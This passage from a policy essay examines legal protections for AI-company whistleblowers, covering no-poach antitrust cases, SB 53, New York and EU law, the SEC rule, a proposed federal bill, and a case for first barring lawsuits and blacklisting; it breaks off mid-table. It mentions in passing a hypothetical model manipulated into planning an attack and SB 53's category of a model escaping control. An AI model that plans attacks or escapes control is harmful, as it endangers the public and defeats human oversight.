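Competition law can reach some true statements that section 1050 misses, because it prohibits the agreement between employers, regardless of what they told each other. The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) set out the US government's view that employers that compete for workers may be committing a crime if they agree not to hire "current, former, or potential workers". The agreement can be unwritten or even unspoken, and it is illegal even if the companies never carry it out. Investigators may infer an agreement if one company invites another to join such a plan and the other then acts accordingly.

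If the engineer's old company asks a rival not to hire her and the rival then rejects her, she has some evidence of an agreement. The rival will say that it ignored the request and preferred another candidate. If it did decide alone, there was no agreement and the rival has not broken this law.

The guidelines mostly concern agreements about whole groups of workers, but competition law can also help an individual. In *Radovich v. National Football League* (1957), the US Supreme Court allowed a suit by William Radovich, a football player who had left his team for a rival league. He alleged that the NFL had blacklisted him and threatened to penalise any affiliated club that hired him. A whistleblower could make a similar claim against AI companies if she could prove that they had agreed to shut her out. She would still have to persuade a judge that the agreement harmed competition as well as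 her.

WSGR's *2026 Antitrust Year in Preview* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that federal authorities have had little success prosecuting no-poach agreements. They won their first guilty verdict in a criminal trial over labour-market competition in April 2025, but it was for fixing wages. A Nevada jury convicted Eduardo Lopez, a former executive of a home nursing agency. His own messages, which referred to a "mutual agreement" with competitors on pay, were important evidence. He received 40 months in custody.

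Two other developments in WSGR's review could help someone who discovers an agreement late. A federal appeals court let naval engineers sue over an alleged no-poach agreement after the normal deadline because the companies had allegedly kept it secret and unwritten. In Britain, Sky escaped a fine for colluding with other broadcasters on freelancers' pay because it had reported the conduct. Such immunity gives every company in a secret agreement a reason to report it, which helps when the victims have no evidence of their own.

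### The Silicon Valley no-poaching case

Leading technology companies have secretly coordinated on recruitment before. In 2010, Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled a federal complaint about promises not to recruit each other's staff. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the settlement, senior executives at Apple and Adobe had agreed by May 2005 not to *cold call* each other's employees, meaning approach people who had not applied for a job. Apple made similar deals with Google and Pixar, and Google made one with Intel. Google also agreed not to approach Intuit's staff, in a one-sided deal. Apple put the companies on an internal "Do Not Call List", and Pixar's executives told the personnel department to keep a paper trail. The settlement banned such agreements for five years but did not compensate the workers.

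Workers then brought their own suit. eWeek, citing Reuters, reported that Judge Lucy Koh saw strong evidence that Apple's late co-founder Steve Jobs was a central figure, if not the central one. When Jobs complained that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple employee, Google's Eric Schmidt told him the recruiter would be fired. Jobs forwarded the message to Apple's head of personnel with a smiley face.

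In August 2014 Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too low. Her later decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2015), approved $415 million, on top of $20 million from Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar. The total came to about $6,700 for each of the 64,466 workers before legal fees. It was about 14% of the workers' side's estimate of the loss, which the companies disputed. Over four years, the workers' lawyers had reviewed more than 3.2 million pages and taken part in nearly 100 depositions (sworn interviews before trial).

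The case is only partial evidence about blacklisting, because the companies were not punishing anyone and an Apple engineer could still apply to Google on her own initiative under a ban on cold calls. An arrangement between eBay and Intuit went further. *Justice Department Requires eBay to End Anticompetitive “No Poach” Hiring Agreements* announced the government's 2014 settlement with eBay over limits on hiring as well as recruitment.

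The companies also had a stronger motive than they would have for blacklisting a whistleblower. Each gave up some recruits but kept its own staff and may have saved on wages. A company that refuses to hire a talented safety researcher as a favour to a competitor mostly hurts itself, unless it expects the favour to be returned or is also afraid of her. But blacklisting one person is far easier to hide, because two executives can agree to it in a conversation, while Apple needed a list because many recruiters had to follow the rule.

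### What has happened to AI staff who spoke out

Nobody has publicly proved that an AI company blacklisted an employee for warning about risk. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some signatories said that they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", but they did not say which forms. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. The other two anonymous signatories had already left OpenAI, so it could not fire them. They may have feared losing their equity, being sued or having trouble finding their next job, or they may have wanted privacy.

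Many of the best-known critics have done well:

- **Jan Leike**, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Anthropic hired him within two weeks.
- **Leopold Aschenbrenner** started an investment firm that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.
- **Daniel Kokotajlo** founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI.
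- **Devin Kim** became president of the Center for AI Safety about nine months after xAI fired him, Claims Journal reported.
- **Timnit Gebru**, who left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, founded a research institute a year later. Google says she resigned, while she says it fired her.
- **Margaret Mitchell**, who led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, joined Hugging Face in 2021, the year Google fired her.

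These careers show that speaking out does not always make a person unemployable. They are weaker evidence of whether the leading AI companies will hire critics, since only Leike joined one. The others may not have wanted to, and founding an organisation can be a better way to influence AI than joining another company. But someone might also found an organisation because those companies had quietly excluded her. She could earn a good living at a non-profit and still lose access to unreleased models and the chance of valuable shares.

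Leike's case may also be unusually favourable, because Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously, and a critic of OpenAI was therefore an attractive recruit. Jacob Coxon warned about the whole industry, which gave AI companies less reason to hire him.

In a statement on X quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Any prospective employer could see this accusation. Section 1050 would apply only if it was false, and the researchers would also have to prove that OpenAI knew this and meant to keep them out of work. OpenAI could answer that it was defending itself, since the researchers had published their letter the day before. It is too early to tell whether the accusation has damaged their careers.

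Any list of famous critics understates the risk of blacklisting. Critics who find good jobs announce them and give interviews, while those whom employers shut out may leave the field without ever learning why. People with savings, a strong reputation or a job offer are also more likely to speak under their own names, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer.

A fairer test would compare people who left the same teams at about the same time, some after speaking out and others quietly, and count how many in each group applied to other AI companies and how many of those got interviews. Even if those who spoke out got far fewer interviews, someone would have to see the messages between the companies to learn whether former employers had interfered or rivals had decided on their own.

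## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Each whistleblower law protects a different set of reports, and two reports by the engineer can show the differences. The first is her email about the skipped security test. The second is hypothetical. Instead of publishing the risk assessment, she tells a government official in confidence about the weak filters and the attack that the model planned.

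### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry. In FindLaw's text of the section, an employee may report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, and evidence of a danger alone does not meet that test.

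Her email is therefore protected only if she could reasonably think that skipping the test was illegal. That would have been hard to argue before 2026. SB 53 now requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of that framework, or a misleading public statement about such risks, under the general law. She has a good case if the company's framework promised the test, but she may have none if it promised only "appropriate testing". Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

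Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that could matter a great deal in AI. Reports about a model often mix evidence of danger with unpublished methods, so a company could say that it fired an employee for revealing the methods. The federal trade-secret immunity would not help her keep her job, because it only protects her from liability. She can lower the risk by describing what went wrong without explaining how the model works.

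### SB 53 and its covered employees

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, added protection for some warnings about dangers that break no law. This protection covers only a *covered employee*, defined on FindLaw as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include everyone who works on information security, since the harmful theft of a model's weights is one such incident, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

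An earlier draft of California's AI safety bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill's sponsor later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

The danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The engineer's second report fails this test even if she is a covered employee, because a person manipulated her model into planning the attack. LawAI points out that cyberattacks directed by people do not count, whatever their scale.

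Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It is unclear whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and inform their directors every quarter. Anyone eligible may use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim if the company punishes her. The law does not explicitly forbid the company to try to identify her.

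The law is stronger on contracts. LawAI had criticised the draft for banning only rules and policies that prevent reporting, because that ban might not cover individual agreements. The final text, also on FindLaw, forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. If a judge grants an employee temporary relief, it stays in force while the company appeals.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for unclear remedies and for not providing compensatory or punitive damages. An employee can combine SB 53 with other state remedies, but those are most certain when she has also reported a violation. If she reported only a danger, she might have to argue that firing her was against public policy, and it is hard to predict whether she would win.

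### New York's two laws

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section, so staff there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. In some ways, section 740 protects them better than any California law does. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. They may report a violation or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and harm to one person can be enough. They normally have to try in good faith to tell the employer before going to a public body.

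Section 740 also forbids acts that would damage a former employee's current or future employment, which should include many kinds of blacklisting. The engineer's second report would probably be protected if she worked in Manhattan. It would not be protected if she worked in San Francisco, although most leading AI companies have their headquarters in or near that city.

### The European directive

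The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It protects former staff, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and unpaid trainees, as well as colleagues or relatives whom a company might punish instead. To be protected, a whistleblower must reasonably believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. She may report to an authority without telling the company first.

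Article 19 forbids every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, financial loss, a negative reference, and blacklisting through a formal or informal industry-wide agreement.

Article 21 also limits the reporter's legal liability. If she reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and she can ask a court to dismiss claims for defamation or disclosure of trade secrets. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime in doing so, such as hacking.

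The separation matters because a company that sues over a leaked document can often truthfully say that it would sue anyone who leaked it, and that defence might succeed under a law that only forbids retaliation. Under Article 21 the company's motive is irrelevant, because a person whose report qualifies is not liable for the disclosure. US statutes mostly forbid employers to discriminate in the terms of someone's employment, so they do not easily cover a claim for damages against a person who left two years ago.

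The directive does not protect a report merely because it describes a danger, but the AI Act makes this less of a problem. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing one with weak filters may be a breach. The engineer's second report could qualify for protection if she worked in the EU and gave it to the authorities there.

Her protection would come from the national law that puts the directive into effect, and some countries were slow to pass one. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. An employee in California could hardly rely on any of this in a US court.

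### The SEC's rule and the complaint about OpenAI

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of a form alone. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement for witnesses in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

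OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC under this rule in July 2024. In a letter that the Washington Post published, they said OpenAI's agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its policies protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. The SEC has not announced any case as a result.

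The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it has two serious limits for AI staff. Only the SEC can enforce it, so an employee cannot use it to claim damages. And a dangerous model is not a securities violation unless the company has misled investors about it. Claims that a company misled investors may become more common now that Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have public shareholders.

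### The proposed federal law

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or the right people inside the company.

The bill protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It also protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer's first report might qualify because it describes a security lapse, and her second because it describes a danger that managers knew about and handled badly.

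A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The engineer's $240,000 in back pay would become $480,000. The bill's deadlines are also long, with an outer limit of ten years after the retaliation, which would especially help someone who learns of a blacklisting late.

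No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her to arbitrate before seeking relief. But the bill's arbitration clause covers only her claim against the company. Meta used arbitration to bring its own claim against Sarah Wynn-Williams, and the bill does not explicitly prohibit that.

The bill was still not law in early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill went to a Senate committee on the day of its introduction and lists no later step. In June 2026, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December.

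A House draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, staff could gain federal protections but lose those in SB 53.

In July, some of the lawmakers who wrote the draft introduced a smaller bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The summary of the bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers audits and incident reports but does not mention whistleblowers. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this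 Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The four forms under each law

The table assumes that the report itself qualifies for protection.

| | California section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU directive | SEC Rule 21F-17 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firing** | Forbidden | Forbidden for covered employees | Forbidden by name | Outside the rule's main aim, but a related federal law forbids it after a report to the SEC | Forbidden by name |
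| **Loss of equity** | Not named, but probably forbidden as retaliation | Not named, but probably forbidden as retaliation | Forbidden as a financial loss | Forbidden if the company uses it to stop reports to the SEC | Not named, and the remedy for unvested shares is uncertain |
| **Lawsuit** | Not named, with an exception for trade secrets | Not named, but contracts may not prevent protected reports | The reporter is not liable | Forbidden if it enforces a confidentiality agreement against a report to the SEC | Not named, but contracts cannot waive the employee's rights |
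| **Blacklisting** | Not named, but a new employer may not punish a report made in an old job | Not named | Forbidden by name | Outside the rule's main aim | Forbidden by name |

Of the four forms of retaliation, US law covers firing best and lawsuits worst. Even the federal bill, which names blacklisting, does not mention lawsuits.

### Dangers that break no law

LawAI recommends that US law protect reports of any substantial and specific danger. Congress has used this standard for federal employees for decades, and Illinois applies a similar one to workers in general, so courts have experience with it. It also does not require employees to estimate whether the number of people who might die exceeds a threshold such as 50.

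The federal bill comes close, but *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the words about a failure to respond. An employee would otherwise have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response as adequate. The phrase has a sensible purpose, since a company that is fixing a danger it found has done nothing wrong. But such a company loses little if the law also protects the employee who reported the danger, because it only has to refrain from retaliating against her.

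A harder problem is that the engineer's report could be fully protected and still go to an official who cannot act on it. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act where nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### People who are not on the payroll

Neither California law covers contractors, except perhaps those who work so much like employees that a court would treat them as employees. Former staff may not be covered either, because both laws protect an "employee". SB 53 also requires that the employee be responsible for certain risks, and someone who has resigned no longer is.

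The federal bill would fix this but would still not cover many outside evaluators. A researcher at METR, for example, may test a company's unreleased model without taking any money from the company. If she finds that the company misreported her results, it can cut off her access, and she would have no claim under the bill. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They compare the problem to *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

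The argument against this is that companies give most evaluators access voluntarily, and a cautious company might admit fewer of them if ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of access can be a fair reason to end it. A law could reduce the problem by protecting evaluators only when they report to the government, and by letting companies end access on a date agreed in advance.

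None of these US bills properly addresses the vulnerability of employees on visas, whose employers can withdraw their visa petitions. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a petition because of a protected report should count as retaliation. A worker with credible evidence of retaliation could then, without having to win her case first, get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending.

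### Disclosure to the public

SB 53, section 1102.5 and the federal bill do not cover disclosures to the press. The EU directive protects them in limited cases. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively.

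Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the federal bill, with an exclusion for classified information. They argue that this would burden companies less than detailed regulation, since companies could move quickly as long as staff were free to raise the alarm. They call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the US, but federal employees already have some. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. He had first gone to his supervisor and to an inspector general, but neither acted.

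The risk of helping attackers is a good reason not to go this far for AI. LawAI suggests a law could protect only reports made to a secure government office. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to SB 53 partly because it protects more disclosures while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

The proposed futility condition is also very easy to meet. As long as no agency has clear power over AI dangers, almost any employee could reasonably believe an official report would achieve nothing. A narrower rule might protect the engineer's 28 pages of findings but not the two pages of attack prompts.

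### Equity and penalties

Courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. The engineer would have received shares worth $1.2 million over the two years before judgment. If those shares count, her double back pay rises from $480,000 to $2.88 million, before the court deducts any shares from her new employer. Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to the remedy, and Sayidali and colleagues suggest a sentence that expressly lists taking back equity as a form of retaliation.

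Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could then pay $50 million, compared with $10,000 under section 1102.5. Managers who retaliated deliberately could go to prison.

With millions of dollars at stake, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work would also have a strong incentive to file a safety complaint first, particularly if the law presumed retaliation for 90 days after a complaint, as Gitau and colleagues recommend. She would still need a reasonable belief in a real danger, and the company could defeat the claim with earlier records of her performance. Making the company repay her actual loss in shares seems easy to defend. Doubling it is harder to justify, because the extra money serves mainly to deter, and a fine could do that without adding to the employee's incentive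 to complain.

### Suits by the company

The federal bill does not make clear whether a company can sue an employee who speaks out. Bullock and Arnold reasonably read its ban on waivers as making confidentiality agreements unenforceable against protected disclosures. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the federal trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. A company could therefore argue that revealing a trade secret to report a danger that broke no law was not a lawful act, and that the bill does not protect it.

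The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in March 2026 that unenforceable agreements still discourage reports, so even a clear rule of this kind would come late. Sayidali and colleagues therefore want a version of Rule 21F-17 for AI. Gitau and colleagues propose wording that would forbid companies from imposing, enforcing or threatening to enforce any agreement that staff could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. That would cover a lawyer's threatening letter as well as the contract itself.

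It would still not provide immunity from claims for defamation or theft of trade secrets, because these do not depend on an agreement. A ban on all retaliatory lawsuits could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects the right to take a dispute to court. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not halt an employer's well-founded suit, even one brought to retaliate. Congress would run less constitutional risk if it removed the employee's liability, as Article 21 does in Europe. A company could then still file its claim, but a judge would have to dismiss it once the employee showed that her report qualified.

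## The case for barring lawsuits and blacklisting first

US law covers firing better than any other form of retaliation. *The minimum* is a proposal to start instead with lawsuits and blacklisting, and to bar at least those. The blogger thezvi suggested it in a June 2024 post about the open letter on a right to warn. He treated firing, loss of equity and suits for damages as separate matters, and wrote that asking companies not to sue or "blackball" people for sounding the alarm, "at a minimum, seems highly reasonable".

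The suggestion takes up two sentences, and nobody seems to have published the whole argument for it. But most of the parts exist in separate sources, and together they make four claims:

1. A company may reasonably stop employing someone it does not trust with secrets. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI relied on the same idea when he criticised the open letter.
2. That reason does not extend to ruining the person afterwards. thezvi implies this by separating firing from lawsuits.
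3. Firing has a bounded cost, while a lawsuit can exceed everything a person owns. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, wrote that OpenAI's staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages" after the company withdrew its threat to their vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues describe a researcher who wonders whether the company will "sue them into the ground even if they’d eventually win".
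4. A ban on lawsuits is easy to check. A company cannot sue someone without making a claim that names her and describes what she did.

### What each punishment costs one researcher

Suppose a senior researcher at a private AI company earns $400,000 a year. She has $2 million in vested shares and $300,000 in savings, so her net worth is $2.3 million. She also has $1.5 million in unvested shares. She publishes evidence that the company has released a dangerous model. If she were fired, she would need six months to find another job.

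| What the company does | What she loses | What she still has |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires her** | $1.5 million in unvested shares and $200,000 in pay | $2.3 million |
| **Cancels her vested shares** | $2 million | $0.3 million |
| **Sues her and loses** | $0.5 million in defence costs | $1.8 million |
| **Sues her and wins $5 million** | $5.5 million | A debt of $3.2 million |

Unlike the other punishments, which take what an employee already has, firing takes only income she expected to earn. She keeps everything she owned before, except what she spends on living costs.

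The figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic. Vested shares make up 87% of her wealth, close to the 85% that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Defence costs of $500,000 are not much more than Tyler Shultz's parents paid even though no lawsuit was filed. The $5 million judgment is the most speculative figure, although the contract can help a company win such a judgment. OpenAI's old exit agreement, quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, made anyone who broke its main promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

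The example supports the claim about bounded costs, but only for the worst case. If she publishes, the company will very probably fire her and probably won't sue. Suppose the chance of being fired is 90%, the chance of a lawsuit is 5%, and she would lose one lawsuit in five. Her average loss from firing is then $1.53 million (90% of $1.7 million). A lawsuit would cost her $1.5 million on average ($500,000 for her defence plus a one-in-five chance of owing $5 million), and 5% of that is $75,000. Firing therefore costs her about 20 times as much on average. The case for barring lawsuits first depends on how much worse it is to be ruined than to lose a large sum. Most people care about that difference, which is why they insure their houses against unlikely fires.

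Bankruptcy also puts a rough limit on the loss. If it cleared the $5 million debt, she would lose nearly all she owned but could keep her future wages. However, a company suing over a deliberate disclosure has a strong reason to try to prove malice, and proving it could stop bankruptcy from clearing the debt.

### Why vested equity belongs in the minimum

Bankruptcy would leave the researcher with little or nothing, while cancelling her vested shares would leave her with $300,000. If the aim is to protect people from ruin, it makes little sense to forbid a lawsuit and allow the cancellation.

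The two punishments also reinforce each other. She needs $500,000 to defend herself and has only $300,000 in cash. The rest of her wealth is in shares, so the company could keep her out of one tender offer and force her to settle a case she would have won. A ban on lawsuits would remove this danger, but she still could not use most of her wealth.

Employees can also lose equity because they are fired. Hilton says OpenAI once had a clause like this for people fired over a breach of confidentiality. Under such a clause, the researcher's loss from being fired for a leak rises from $1.7 million to $3.7 million, so a rule that allowed firing because the loss is limited would rest on a false assumption. OpenAI has dropped the clause, but another company could adopt one.

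Losing trust in an employee does not justify taking her vested shares, which she earned while the company still trusted her. Canceling the shares of someone who sold a model's weights to a rival seems fair, but the company could ask a court to do that after proving the theft. Unvested shares are different, because if the company may end her job, it is hard to argue that it must let her shares keep vesting.

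thezvi's two sentences mention equity as a separate matter and leave it out of the minimum. The example suggests that this is a mistake, at least for vested shares and the chance to sell them on the same terms as other former employees.

### How far lost trust justifies punishment

Achiam warned the signatories of the open letter that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might publicise what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. These accounts are compatible, because Askell describes objecting inside the company, while Achiam worried about people who take their objections outside.

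A company therefore has a good reason to stop employing someone who publishes its secrets, but lost trust is a poor reason to fire someone for an internal report. The minimum makes most sense as the protection a company owes even to someone whose disclosure it can reasonably object to. Someone who only emailed her director should have more.

Contacts with outside evaluators are harder to classify. Constantin reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. An employer can fairly dislike this, since it cannot check what the messages contained. But the three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026)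 reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

If lost trust is enough to justify firing, OpenAI does not have to show that the researchers revealed anything. This is a serious drawback of the minimum, because colleagues cannot tell what will destroy the company's trust next. Korbak and colleagues wrote that when conduct goes from normal to a reason for dismissal within a month, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

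The law on company lawyers offers a precedent for allowing the firing but no further retaliation. Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer of Gambro, which sold kidney-dialysis equipment in Illinois. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of some dialysers that did not meet federal standards. Gambro fired him, and he reported the dialysers to the federal regulator, which seized them. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court held that he could not sue over the dismissal, partly because clients must be able to trust their lawyers. But the state's professional rules required lawyers to reveal information when necessary to prevent death or serious injury, so Gambro could hardly have sued him for the report.

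Other courts have been less willing to allow the dismissal. In 1994 the California Supreme Court let in-house lawyers sue over some firings of this kind, provided they could prove their case without breaking their clients' confidence. The precedent therefore supports protecting the disclosure more strongly than it supports permitting the firing. Even a profession with such strict duties of secrecy makes an exception for preventing deaths.

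A company could reply that it still needs secrecy after an employee leaves. She remembers how its models work, and since the company can no longer threaten her job, only the threat of a lawsuit can discourage her from talking. This is a good argument for letting companies sue people who sell or publish technical secrets, but not for letting them sue someone who reveals that a model failed a safety test, unless the company has a right to hide the failure from the people it endangers.

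The need to protect secrets gives a company even less reason to blacklist a researcher. Keeping her out of work does not make her forget what she knows, and it may make her more willing to sell it.

thezvi defends leaving some punishment in place on different grounds. The blogger thinks people break confidentiality too readily, and that someone who sees a grave enough danger should disclose it anyway and accept the consequences. A high price might discourage people with trivial complaints. In the example the researcher would still lose $1.7 million under the minimum, so the price would remain high. The trouble is that it selects for wealth as well as conviction. An early employee with $20 million in vested shares can afford to publish a weak complaint, while a recent recruit who needs her visa may stay silent about a serious one.

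### What a ban on lawsuits would and would not reveal

A ban on lawsuits is easier to apply than a ban on firing because it need not depend on motive. Suppose a company signs a *covenant not to sue*, a binding promise not to bring a stated kind of legal claim, in this case claims over disclosures of serious danger. If it later sues a researcher over a disclosure, she can use the covenant as a defence. The judge only has to decide whether the covenant covers her disclosure, so she does not need the company's internal messages to prove that it wanted to punish her.

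A good ban would also cover lawyers' threatening letters and private arbitrations, which outsiders seldom see. A public covenant would weaken such letters, because a researcher's lawyer could quickly tell her that the threat was empty. This works only if the wording is clear. If the covenant covers only "responsible" disclosures made "in good faith", her lawyer will have to tell her that the company might win.

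Blacklisting is hard to check, but a ban on it still belongs in the minimum because companies have no legitimate interest in doing it. Companies could make the ban somewhat more effective by forbidding managers to volunteer anything about a former employee, so that a manager who did so in writing would have broken a specific rule. But most whistleblowers should not rely on such a ban, and a promise not to blacklist gives them much less than a promise not to sue.

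### Whether lawsuits are too rare to matter

OpenAI alone has fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ryan Beiermeister and the three researchers in October 2026. At least these five had raised concerns, whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing them. No AI company is publicly known to have sued a researcher for damages over a warning about AI risk. Critics of the minimum can therefore say that it bars lawsuits, which companies hardly use, but still permits firing, the punishment they use most.

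Some former staff did not worry about lawsuits. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR after leaving OpenAI, signed OpenAI's exit agreement. In a 2024 comment that thezvi reproduces, she said fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed it would be absurd for OpenAI to sue over a true and reasonable statement. But she wanted to be known for keeping her agreements, partly so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

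Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements held back more criticism than non-disparagement clauses. She also mentioned that companies have informal power over critics, since they can be less keen to collaborate with them or make life harder for their colleagues, and that many researchers want to be neutral experts. A ban on lawsuits does little about any of these. In particular, it does not help someone who stays silent because she gave her word, unless the company also releases her from the promise.

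The open letter is better evidence that legal threats matter. Six of the seven people who signed it by name had already left the companies they were criticising. Even so, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that the signatories' agreements might explain the lack of detail, in which case the companies could still silence people they could no longer fire.

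Other possible explanations are that the signatories had few specific dangers to report, or that they felt bound by their promises, as Barnes did. But the lack of lawsuits does not show that the threat is harmless, because companies never have to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. If AI companies do not intend to sue people over safety warnings, they would give up very little by making a binding promise not to.

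### A floor that becomes a ceiling

Lawmakers who pass the minimum may consider the problem solved. A company could also advertise its covenant not to sue as whistleblower protection while it continued to fire people. Constantin reports that the House Democrats' October letter asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could answer such a request by offering the minimum, which would sound generous but leave out the promise not to fire.

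The danger is greatest in a federal law that overrides state laws. Such a law could ban retaliatory lawsuits nationwide but void California's ban on firing people for protected reports, which would be a major loss. A federal version of the minimum should therefore state that it doesn't take away any protection employees already have.

With that condition, the minimum would add to the law, because neither California's law nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act clearly stops a company from suing. One reason to start with lawsuits is to fill the biggest gap, and people can support starting there without believing that firing is acceptable.

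### How to avoid sheltering theft

An immunity from lawsuits could help a thief who poses as a whistleblower. Protecting only reports to a secure government office, as LawAI suggests, would make theft much harder to disguise, but it would give no protection to someone whose report the office ignored. A more flexible rule would limit the immunity by both content and recipient:

| What she reveals | To a regulator or the company's board | To the public |
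|---|---|---|
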